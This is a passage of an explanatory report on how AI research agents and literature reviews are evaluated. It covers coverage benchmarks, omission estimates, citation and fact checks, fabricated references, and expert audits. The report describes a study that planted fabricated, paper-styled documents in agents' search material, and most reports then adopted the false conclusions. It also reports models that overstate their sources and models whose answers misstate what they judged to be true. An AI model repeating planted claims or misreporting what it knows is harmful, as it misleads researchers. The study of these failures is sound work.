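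The team started from 48 Wikipedia articles and followed links up to three steps from each, which produced a tree of connected topics for every article. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, selected parts of these trees and wrote 144 research questions about them. Every link in a selected part became one scoring point, which checks whether the report covers the relationship between the two linked topics. There are 44,102 points, or about 306 per question. The agents see only the question.

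Breadth measures how many of the main research directions a report covers. Each question has ten directions, and all ten count equally, so one with many points can't dominate. A report that misses a general point can earn back part of the credit by covering the more specific points beneath it. Depth measures how far the report follows chains of related knowledge within a direction. The best-developed chains get the most weight, and if the report skips a link, everything further along that chain earns less. The overall score for a question is the geometric mean,

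$$S = \sqrt{B \times D},$$

where *B* is breadth and *D* is depth. A report with a breadth of 80 and a depth of 20 scores 40, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the 16 agents, with 57.04% overall, 53.09% for breadth and 61.91% for depth. Grok 4.5 followed with 50.98% overall, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.80%. All 16 agents scored higher on depth than on breadth. The formula may explain some of that gap, since the depth score favours a report's best chains, but the gap also fits the worry that agents pursue a few directions well and miss others entirely.

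The percentages depend heavily on which model built the tree, so they don't measure a report's absolute coverage of a topic. Huang and colleagues had another model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild the trees, questions and scoring points, and compared four agents on ten cases. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its score fell from 56.84% to 40.20% and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. The model that built the original trees came from the same family as Claude Opus 5. Wikipedia is also a poor guide to what happened in a technical field last month. Experts in the field can rate coverage directly, as they do in LitReview Arena, though they too can miss omissions.

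### What carries over to AI research

Paywalls matter much less in AI research, where most papers are free on arXiv, so a library login would probably not double the number of papers found. But websites can still block automated requests, and an index of abstracts still omits anything that appears only in a paper's main text. Passing mentions could cause just as much confusion, because AI papers name many earlier methods that they neither test nor discuss.

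Free access doesn't guarantee good recall, either. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven deep research agents the topics of 72 highly cited surveys about language models and compared the papers they found with 3,815 that the surveys cite. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, had 20.9% recall and 29.3% precision. Three newer agents reached at most 25.1% recall, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. These figures are somewhat harsh because an agent gets no credit for relevant papers that the surveys left out.

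Agents also overlook papers that appear in their search results. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna had to identify papers from 540 detailed questions. With its original search method, there were 333 cases in which the right paper didn't appear in the results and the agent didn't open it. Keyword searches cut this number to 64. But the number of cases in which the right paper appeared and the agent didn't open it rose from 67 to 277, so accuracy improved only from 17.8% to 24.6%.

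The plume test also had the advantage of a fixed phrase, "Spanish plume", which Schultz could search for to get a nearly complete list. AI researchers may use several names for one idea, and nobody has a complete list of the papers on, say, how to detect deception in language models.

One substitute is to pool many searches. In *ScholarQuest*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,111 computer science queries. They reworded each query in several ways and ran the versions through Google, arXiv and Semantic Scholar. They added papers that cited, or were cited by, the best results, and had several language models judge which papers were relevant. The best search system found 35% of the papers on these lists. Its real recall is probably lower, because the lists leave out relevant papers that all the pooled searches missed. For 100 of the queries, PhD researchers also searched for missing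 papers and corrected the lists.

### Estimating omissions without a complete list

In 1896 C. G. J. Petersen worked out how to estimate a fish population from two catches by counting the fish that appear in both. The same method can estimate the number of relevant papers from the overlap between two searches.

Say one search finds 40 relevant papers, another finds 35, and 20 are on both lists. The search that found 35 picked up 20 of the other's 40, or half. If it also found half of all the relevant papers, there must be 70 in total. In general,

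$$N \approx \frac{N_A \times N_B}{N_{AB}} = \frac{40 \times 35}{20} = 70,$$

where *N* is the total, *N<sub>A</sub>* and *N<sub>B</sub>* are the numbers that each search found, and *N<sub>AB</sub>* is the number that both found. The two lists contain 40 + 35 − 20 = 55 different papers, so about 15 are missing from both.

The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derived a more exact formula for the number missing,

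$$\frac{(N_A - N_{AB} + 1)(N_B - N_{AB} + 1)}{N_{AB}},$$

which gives about 17 here, with a standard deviation of about 8. Anything from 9 to 25 missing papers would be unsurprising.

Both formulas assume that the searches are independent, so a paper's presence on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other, and that all papers are equally easy to find. AI search tools can easily break both assumptions. Suppose that 100 relevant papers exist but two tools use the same index, which contains only 60 of them. One tool finds 40 of the 60, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The estimate is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, which is the number of relevant papers in the index. The tools found 50 different papers between them, so the estimate suggests that 10 are missing when the true number is 50. Tools that rank papers in similar ways cause a milder version of this error, because they find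 the same famous papers and miss the same obscure ones. This makes the overlap larger than chance would produce, which lowers the estimate.

The plume test provides a check on this estimate, because the true total is known to be 102 articles. Codex found 42 and ChatGPT found 40. The five tools found 57 different articles in total, so these two lists must share at least 42 + 40 − 57 = 25. The estimate is therefore at most 42 × 40 / 25, or about 67, which is well below the true total. Both tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and probably met many of the same barriers.

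People's searches have the same weakness. Webster and Kemp describe a medical review for which one author found 177 relevant papers and another found 265, with 171 in common. Their formula gives an estimate of about four relevant papers that both missed. But both authors read through the same set of roughly 8,000 papers, so the estimate excludes any that the database search failed to retrieve.

Two tools from different companies aren't necessarily independent. Tay warns in *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me* that Elicit, Consensus and Undermind all depend on abstracts and full texts that publishers have a commercial reason to close off. If a large publisher did so, all three could lose the same papers at once, and the overlap between their results wouldn't reveal the loss. Running one tool twice doesn't solve the problem, because two runs can differ a good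 deal and still miss the same papers. Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, found that four AI tools gave unstable results from run to run and had little overlap with a librarian's list.

The estimate can also be too high if one search covers mainly journals and the other mainly preprints, because the two will then overlap little. More elaborate models are meant to correct for such patterns, but different models give different estimates. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a medical review for which one model estimated 82 missing articles and another 127.

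An evaluator can still get a useful estimate by making the two searches as different as possible, for instance by comparing an AI agent's list with one that a researcher built by following citations from a few known papers. Before counting the overlap, the evaluator has to remove irrelevant papers and match each preprint with its published version, or one paper will be counted as two and the estimate will be too high. When the searches share sources, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. An estimate of 15 missing papers is then good evidence that the report is incomplete, but an estimate near zero may only mean that both searches used the same sources.

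## Checking that citations exist and support the text

After looking for what a report left out, an evaluator has to check the references it included. Software can easily check whether the cited papers exist, even for thousands of references. Deciding whether a paper supports a particular sentence takes more work, and current systems fail that check far more often.

### Four checks

An evaluator can put each citation through four checks, starting with the cheapest:

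1. Does the cited work exist? Software searches for the title in databases such as Crossref and arXiv, then on the open web, and a person looks into whatever it can't find.
2. Do the title, authors and link belong to the same work? The software opens the link and compares the details.
3. Does the work support the sentence? A person or an AI judge finds the relevant passage and compares it with the sentence, including any numbers and conditions.
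4. Is it the right source for the point? A specialist may know of an original paper, a later correction or a better test.

A failed search doesn't prove that a paper is invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as fabricated after checking them by hand. Counting every suspicious reference as fabricated could have overstated the problem about fifteenfold.

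Searching for the title alone isn't enough either. One of those 30 references had a real title and the right conference, but all four authors were wrong and no paper in the proceedings started on the page it gave. Not every discrepancy is a fabrication, though. A preprint's year and venue often change when a conference accepts it, so *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counted only works that don't exist and author lists that are substantially wrong.

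A mismatched citation does not prove that a language model was involved. *GhostCite* (2026) found the same wrong title for a well-known 2020 paper, AugMix, in 16 papers at major AI conferences. It also traced a case in which one paper got the details of a citation wrong and later papers copied the mistake.

The third check can fail even when the sentence is true. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes chemistry agents that planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. These citations would have misled a chemist who looked them up to adapt a synthesis.

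The fourth check is the hardest to automate. Suppose a report gives a method's benchmark score and cites a later paper that copied the score into a comparison table. The citation passes the other three checks, but a reader who follows it won't find the original settings or learn whether anyone has corrected the number. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from August 2026, found no benchmark that audits the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

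### Computing precision and recall for citations

The third check produces citation precision (*P*, the share of citations that support their sentence) and citation recall (*R*, the share of sentences needing support that have it). As with searches, evaluators often combine the two into F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Take a short invented report with ten sentences that need support. Two have no citation. The other eight have 12 citations between them, of which nine support their sentence and three don't. Two of the eight sentences have only a single bad citation each, so six of the ten sentences have support. Then

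$$P = \frac{9}{12} = 0.75, \qquad R = \frac{6}{10} = 0.60, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67.$$

Deleting the three bad citations would raise precision to 1 and F1 to 0.75 without supporting any more of the report's sentences. Deleting the four unsupported sentences as well would bring both measures to 1. A system can therefore score well by writing less, so the scores mean little unless the evaluator also reports coverage. An invented paper also lowers the scores by the same amount as a slightly misread one, so it makes sense to count fabrications separately.

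Someone checking citations by hand will probably have to check a sample. If 35 of 50 randomly chosen citations support their sentences, the estimated precision is 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a good system from a bad one, but not to rank two similar ones.

### Fabrication has fallen, but unsupported citations remain

Language models without search used to invent many of their references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. In the OpenScholar team's tests, GPT-4o without retrieval fabricated 78% to 90% of its citations to recent literature. The two teams asked about different material, so the higher figures don't necessarily mean the later model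 was worse. A model has seen much less about a recent specialist paper than about a famous one.

Newer models vary widely in how often they fabricate citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten models and found fabrication rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The older GPT-4o-mini fabricated 45.3%. The real papers that GPT-5-mini named had been cited a median of 1,036 times, so even its correct references would be a poor guide to last month's research.

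Search makes it much easier to cite something real. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. The team's software extracted each citation with its sentence, fetched the cited page, and had an AI judge decide whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The team, at the accounting firm PwC, published the results in May 2026, so the models are several generations behind those of December. The table shows five of the 14.

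| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Fewer than half of GPT-5.4's citations supported the sentences they were attached to, although nearly all of its links led to working pages on the right subject. A reader who clicked on a few links might have stopped checking before noticing the problem.

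These figures are probably somewhat harsh. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to every uncited sentence before it, including any that the citation was not meant to support. The judge also failed citations in uncertain cases. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, which is few for a test of this size. But the same rules applied to every model, so the scoring alone can't easily explain the 38-point gap between the best and worst models in the table.

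Cited pages supported the text less often when agents were allowed to search more. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on tool calls (each a single search or page fetch) from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages did not fall similarly. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop in support to the models mixing up facts from different sources when they have too many to combine. The scoring rule could account for part of the fall, if agents that search more also write longer passages before each citation.

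### Claims stronger than their sources

A yes-or-no check doesn't work well for the most important sentences in a synthesis, which draw a conclusion from several papers. Each paper may support part of the conclusion while the whole goes further than any of them. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured this problem, which it calls smoothing, in October 2026 with much newer models.

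In one of their examples, a report on image generation concluded that models which produce an image as a sequence of tokens looked more promising than designs built around Stable Diffusion. It cited the paper on Emu3, a token-based model whose images people preferred to those of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. But a table in the same paper shows that Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automatic benchmark. Another paper the report cited gives further evidence that the conclusion holds only under some conditions. A researcher who read only the report could have dropped a competitive approach.

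To find such cases, Singha Roy and colleagues extract the main conclusions from a report and run two AI agents over all the documents it cites. A support agent collects evidence for each conclusion, and a skeptic agent collects evidence that limits or contradicts it. The evidence is then grouped by topic, which puts the human ratings and the benchmark score for Emu3 side by side, and an AI judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The researchers count scores of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe. These are the results on the largest of four question sets, with about 65 reports per system.

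| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

No system got below 22% on any of the four sets. The exact percentages depend on the judge, since an agent told to look for qualifications will find some for almost any general statement. The differences between systems are more reliable because all seven went through the same process. They suggest that overstatement isn't an inevitable result of summarising.

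The cause of smoothing is less clear. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Singha Roy and colleagues found that reading the full documents can reduce smoothing. But Luna was still one of the two best systems, so reading habits can't explain most of the ranking. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, with Gemini as the extreme case, yet for any one system the reports with more documents were no worse than the others. This is slightly at odds with Onweller and colleagues' finding about search depth, though they ran a different test, in which they deliberately changed the search limit and measured single facts.

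### Invented references at NeurIPS

Invented references have also reached the published papers that AI systems read. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, reported on its scan of 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the main AI conferences. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 fabricated citations. It gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, about 1.1% of those scanned either way. At least three reviewers had read each paper.

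Some of the citation errors should have been obvious. One citation credited a real paper to "John Doe and Jane Smith", another listed the author as "Firstname Lastname", and several had an arXiv number ending in "XXXX". Others were closer to the truth, such as a citation of a well-known paper on faster text generation that got only one author's surname right. At least 13 of the 100 citations came from a single paper.

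GPTZero has a commercial interest in the result, and Shmatko and colleagues say their software wrongly flags some real references, so a person checked every case. One group of authors replied that their flagged reference was a garbled citation of a real paper, and supplied the correct citation. But other audits have found the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found about 300 affected papers among 17,842 from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Russinovich and colleagues estimate that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers has at least two references that are probably fabricated. Their estimate is well above GPTZero's figure, perhaps because GPTZero listed only confirmed cases and believed there were hundreds more.

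The NeurIPS board replied that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated" (full statement in Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). The board suggested that authors might have given a model a partial description of a paper and asked for an entry in BibTeX, the format that most AI researchers use for references. This is plausible, because when *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on that task, only 46% to 54% of their entries were fully correct. Most of the errors were missing details, though, and GPT-5, which invented the most, made up 2.2% of the fields.

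In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica objects that the board should treat an invented reference like an invented experimental result. She argues that authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so a reference to a nonexistent paper is false evidence, whether or not they meant it. She also says that a friend gave a model a complete and correct list of references to reformat before a deadline, and the model added a nonexistent paper with the friend as a co-author. She thinks this shows that accidents happen but doesn't excuse authors who leave no time to check. One reader replied that many citations are a formality, and that the seriousness of a false one should depend on the statement it was meant to support.

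The board's point is about whether the findings hold, and Jessica's is about what authors vouch for when they publish. Nobody has tested whether the findings hold. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* notes that GPTZero did not check the affected papers for factual errors. A false reference does harm even if the findings are right, because other authors may copy it, as they did with AugMix, and an AI system that gathers references from published papers could do the same.

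NeurIPS had already told reviewers in 2025 to flag fabricated references, and according to Shmatko and colleagues, both NeurIPS and ICLR, another leading AI conference, treat them as grounds for rejection. ICLR has since hired GPTZero to screen future submissions during peer review. The board's statement announced no retractions. arXiv has gone further by threatening to suspend authors for a year.

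### Invented titles in a survey of AI safety

A similar error appeared in a survey that people wrote with some help from language models. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers about 70 research agendas with some 800 links, and many newcomers use it to learn what the field is working on. Soon after it came out, a commenter reported four false entries in the section on AE Studio, a company that funds and carries out safety research. Writing as a member of AE Studio, the commenter also supplied its real publications.

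Three of the entries linked to real work but had invented titles. The commenter said that one of the titles, "Learning Representations of Alignment", did not exist, and called all three plausible composites of the group's themes. The fourth entry, a critique titled "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", didn't seem to exist. Its address contained the words "example-critique", apparently a leftover placeholder.

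Different automatic checks would catch the two kinds of error:

- For the three invented titles, a test of whether the links work would find nothing wrong. A title search would find no such works, but it would wrongly suggest that the research didn't exist. The second check, which opens each link and compares the title there with the one in the survey, would catch all three and supply the correct titles.
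- For the invented critique, the link test should be enough, since the address leads nowhere. Some websites return an ordinary page for a bad address, so it's safer to look for the title on the page as well. A text search for words like "example" in the addresses would also have found it, without going online.

Arb Research says it used language models to help collect links, extract details such as titles, filter out irrelevant papers, sort the rest into agendas and, at the end, format the text. It gave the models one simple task at a time and says it watched the results closely. In reply to a comment, the authors said they had written the review entirely themselves.

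The commenter suspected that a model had made up the entries. A model could have introduced them while extracting or formatting titles, much as happened with reformatting for Jessica's friend. They may also have been sample text that someone added while building the page and forgot to remove. The authors' account doesn't show which explanation is right. The section now lists the group's real publications, and the space for critiques is empty.

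Arb Research had asked ten friends to review the draft and then 50 safety researchers to look at the parts they knew best. Like the NeurIPS reviewers, they may have read for substance without opening every link. The commenter couldn't tell how many other sections had the same problem, but software could find out. Russinovich and colleagues checked one conference's references for about four cents a paper. If a typical paper has 40 references, checking all 800 links at that rate would cost less than a dollar.

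## Checking whether the claims are true

A citation check will pass a sentence that accurately repeats an error in the paper it cites. To find out whether a claim is true, an evaluator has to check it against literature the report doesn't cite.

### How a well-cited sentence can be wrong

The source may be mistaken. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of factual errors in AI-written reports, gives an example from a report on evaluating long texts. According to the report, some researchers had proposed training a dedicated reward model (one that learns to predict human preferences) for this job. The sentence matched the paper it cited, but that paper misdescribed someone else's work, which used existing language models as judges. An automatic fact-checker read the cited paper and passed the sentence.

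Later research may have superseded the source. A 2011 study found no increase in serious cardiovascular events among adults taking ADHD medication, but newer studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A report that cites only the 2011 study misinforms the reader about the drugs' cardiovascular risks, even though it describes that study correctly.

Researchers may also disagree. One report in the DeepFact study called reinforcement learning the "most promising" approach to scheduling construction projects under uncertainty. The expert who checked this found surveys that call the method promising, but little systematic comparison with other methods, and marked the claim inconclusive. A report may also choose its sources selectively, for example by citing a trial with a positive result and leaving out a larger meta-analysis that found no effect.

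It therefore makes sense to record two verdicts for each claim, one on whether the cited source supports it and one on whether it is true. The benchmark *CompareDR* (2026) has its AI judge do this. The judge may use only the cited source for the first verdict, but all the evidence collected for the second. If the software couldn't open a source, the judge must treat the evidence as missing, not as contradicting the claim.

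### Errors in published AI papers

Mistakes in AI papers are common, though most are small. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that runs GPT-5 twice on each paper. The first run looks for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula, an invalid step in a proof or a number that conflicts with a table. The second removes false alarms and flags any mistake that could change a result or mislead a reader.

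The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper across 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. It found at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. In another, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

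The researchers reviewed 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also inserted 90 mistakes into copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. Correcting for both figures would raise the average to about 6.5 mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because real mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than inserted ones.

Many of these mistakes would never reach a synthesis, because a synthesis rarely copies equations from an appendix. But a wrong dataset size easily could, and a citation check wouldn't catch it. The checker also couldn't tell whether repeating an experiment would give the same result, so a paper with no flagged mistakes can still report a finding that others can't reproduce.

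### When an agent meets a false source

An agent could in principle notice that one source conflicts with the others. Zhu, Li and colleagues tested this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), using the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench. For each task, they chose a false conclusion and generated supporting documents in the style of papers, news stories, blogs and posts. They added these to the material available to two open research agents, each run on three models, and to Gemini Deep Research.

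An average of 54.7% of reports endorsed the false conclusion when a false document was present, and none did when it was absent. In the open agents, the document's position in the search results made almost no difference. The adoption rate was 66.2% when the document was near the top and 64.5% when it was near the bottom.

Before the test, five models with web search, including the three that ran the open agents, had each classified every one of these documents as misleading. But the models did not apply the same scrutiny in the middle of a long research task. Telling the agent to verify its evidence lowered the adoption rate, as did having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim, but neither brought it to zero.

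The 54.7% suggests that an agent's agreement with a source is weak evidence that the source is right. It isn't an estimate of how often real reports are wrong, because Zhu and colleagues wrote each document to fit the question and by default presented it as a paper from a respected institution.

### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

The obvious remedy is to have an expert check the report. DeepFact measured how well this works with PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each student wrote six research questions in areas where they had published as first author. Three systems from 2025 answered them: OpenAI's deep research agent running on o3, Gemini Deep Research, and an open system running on a Qwen model. Each student then picked the three reports they felt most confident checking, one from each system.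 The final test set has 15 reports, which implies five students.

The team selected 40 claims from each report, and the expert marked each claim as supported, inconclusive or contradicted. The expert judged the claims against the literature as a whole, and one wrong detail was enough to fail a sentence.

About a quarter of the items were hidden test claims whose answers the team already knew. The team made most of these by inserting an error into a real sentence from the reports. The errors followed a list the team had compiled from real failures, arranged by the stage of research at which they occur.

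| Stage | Typical errors | An error the team inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Invented, misattributed or outdated sources; missing counter-evidence | Two papers on antibiotic resistance swapped, so that each gets credit for the other's finding |
| Analysis | Distorted numbers; correlation presented as cause; cherry-picked evidence | One resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells changed to one per 300 |
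| Generalisation | Dropped conditions; claims about groups nobody studied; certainty from one small study | Grit changed from one of several factors in language learners' listening scores to the primary factor |

The remaining hidden claims were true statements of narrow facts that the team had verified. The experts knew there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

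Working alone, the experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they reported high confidence. About a month after the study, the team showed them the hidden claims and explained how it had made them, and the experts agreed with 99.3% of the official answers. So they had mostly overlooked the errors rather than disagreed about them.

### Audit-then-score

A benchmark built on these first judgements would have been unreliable, so the DeepFact team let AI systems challenge the labels. The procedure, which it calls audit-then-score, works as follows:

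1. The experts label every claim without help. Their labels form the first version of the benchmark.
2. An AI verifier searches the literature and judges the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with the current label, it proposes a new one and gives its evidence.
3. An auditor, in this case the expert, compares the new evidence with the reasons for the old label and accepts the change only if the new case is stronger.
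4. The team updates the benchmark with the accepted changes and only then scores the verifier against it.
5. A stronger verifier repeats the process on the updated version.

The team ran one unaided round and three audits. It told the experts that both they and the verifier could be wrong, and didn't tell them how good each verifier was.

| Round | Source of the AI evidence | Experts' accuracy on hidden claims |
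|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | 60.8% |
| First audit | A general research agent with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| Second audit | The team's own verifier with GPT-4.1 | about 86% |
| Third audit | The team's own verifier with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

In the first audit, the verifier alone was right about roughly 73% of the hidden claims, so the experts who audited it did better than either had alone. They corrected themselves on 22.4% of the claims, and the verifier misled them on only 2.8%. On another 11.2%, expert and verifier were both wrong, and none of those labels improved, because this kind of audit can catch an error only when the two disagree.

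The experts didn't need to settle every disagreement. When the team simulated auditing a random three-quarters of the disagreements in each round, the final accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.2% when it simulated auditing a quarter.

### How far to trust the 90.9%

Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were false. Someone who marked every claim as unsupported, without reading any, would have scored 84%. The unaided experts did much worse, and after three audits they beat that score by only seven points.

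The experts' work was still more useful than blanket rejection, which would throw out all the true claims too. But with so few true claims, overall accuracy doesn't show exactly how many false ones the experts accepted, though the totals give a range. An accuracy of 60.8% means 56 wrong answers. Only 23 of the hidden claims were true, so between 33 and 56 of the wrong answers were false claims that an expert accepted. The experts therefore missed between 28% and 47% of the inserted errors.

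The lopsided mix also makes the improvement harder to interpret. If the audits only made the experts more suspicious, their scores would have risen even if their judgement had not improved. Separate accuracy figures for true and false claims would help show whether this happened. The experts also reviewed the same claims several times, and no comparison group did so without AI evidence. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the extra time.

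None of the experts worked in machine learning. AI researchers might do better, since most of the papers they need are free online. But the team's pilot work suggests that a general background in AI isn't enough. Annotators who specialised in reinforcement learning for language models were slower and made more errors on reports about retrieval-augmented generation, and vice versa.

In the final labels, 27% of the claims from the reports that the team hadn't altered were labelled unsupported. The share across whole reports was probably lower, because the team chose important claims and ones that an AI checker had flagged as doubtful.

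### Automatic verifiers

The team's verifier, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, plans several searches and summarises the documents it finds. It then asks detailed follow-up questions about each document, because a summary often leaves out the condition that decides whether a claim is true. If it still doesn't have enough evidence, it searches once more before giving a verdict.

The team compared it with older fact-checkers such as SAFE and FIRE, which match claims against short search excerpts, and with GPT-Researcher, an open research agent adapted for checking. They counted both inconclusive and contradicted claims as unsupported.

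| Verifier | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | negligible |
| FIRE, GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 87.2% | not reported |

About 60% of the claims in this test were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have scored about the same. The older fact-checkers did no better. They tended to reject any claim for which they couldn't find a matching excerpt, while GPT-Researcher accepted nearly every claim on the right topic.

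DeepFact-Eval's scores are probably somewhat too high, because it supplied the evidence for the second and third audits, which helped shape the labels. On SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims that it had no part in labelling, it agreed with 84.6% of the labels. After reviewing the disagreements, the team estimated its true accuracy at 94.7%, but that estimate depends partly on ten disputed cases, and experts agreed with DeepFact-Eval on four of them.

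It can also miss a small error inside a long sentence. For example, it passed a claim that listed Natural Questions among test sets requiring several steps of reasoning. The rest of the sentence was right, but researchers generally treat Natural Questions as a single-step test.

Checking a report's claims thoroughly costs far more than writing the report. At $1.16 per claim, verifying a report with 200 claims would cost $232, whereas the RMIT team's GPT-5.6 Sol agents produced a report for less than $3. Cheaper models may have narrowed the gap since, but an evaluator will usually have to choose which claims to check.

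### Conclusions broader than the study

Errors of generalisation need special attention because the sentence usually sounds reasonable and stays close to its source. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. In one of the original studies, the drug dulaglutide, given weekly at one of two doses, improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment for young people with the disease, without mentioning the dose or the period.

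Llama 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. The Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals in how broadly they generalised. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with experts who had summarised the same medical articles for a journal. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request.

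These rates depend on a strict definition, which counted a summary as broader if it turned a past-tense result into the present tense, for instance by changing "was associated" to "is associated". In every test condition, the older models produced as many overgeneralised summaries as summaries that changed tense, so tense may account for much of the effect. AI researchers often write about results in the present tense, so an evaluator in this field would do better to check whether a summary leaves out the conditions behind a result, such as the model, the dataset or the prompt.

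One possible cause is that models rate sweeping statements as more convincing than people do. In a follow-up survey, *Generics in science communication*, they rated general scientific conclusions higher than either laypeople or scientists did.

Sources overgeneralise as well. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts on AI evaluation draw a conclusion about "AI" in general from tests of particular models. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), Thelwall had a language model rate how strongly different parts of papers stated the main claim. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. An AI system that reads only abstracts can therefore summarise them faithfully and still overstate the findings.

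Current models make a related mistake about AI research by exaggerating how much earlier papers have established. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from papers accepted at a 2026 conference on language models. Those papers had appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind kept them out of the search results.

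In 43 cases, a model claimed that an earlier paper completely or almost completely answered the question. An independent check found that 34 of these claims were wrong. When the models checked the cited papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims. GPT-6 Astra showed the largest gap between what it could judge and what it reported. It correctly called 98% of the questions unstudied when asked for a yes or no, but made this clear in only 8% of its ordinary answers.

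Such answers could lead a researcher to drop a question that is still open. When Zyskind had other AI models read the answers and give advice, they almost never recommended dropping the project, but nobody has run the test with human researchers. A fairly simple remedy is to build each answer from the model's yes-or-no judgement and its separate checks of the papers, which raised Astra's share of clear answers from 8% to 95%. As in the test with false documents, the models could already catch the error but needed a separate step to do it.

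### Accuracy by type of statement

Some kinds of statement are more likely to be false than others. Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, analyses a dataset, searches the literature and writes reports on what it finds. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three of the system's reports and asked scientists to test them without seeing the code or papers that the system had cited. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

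| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
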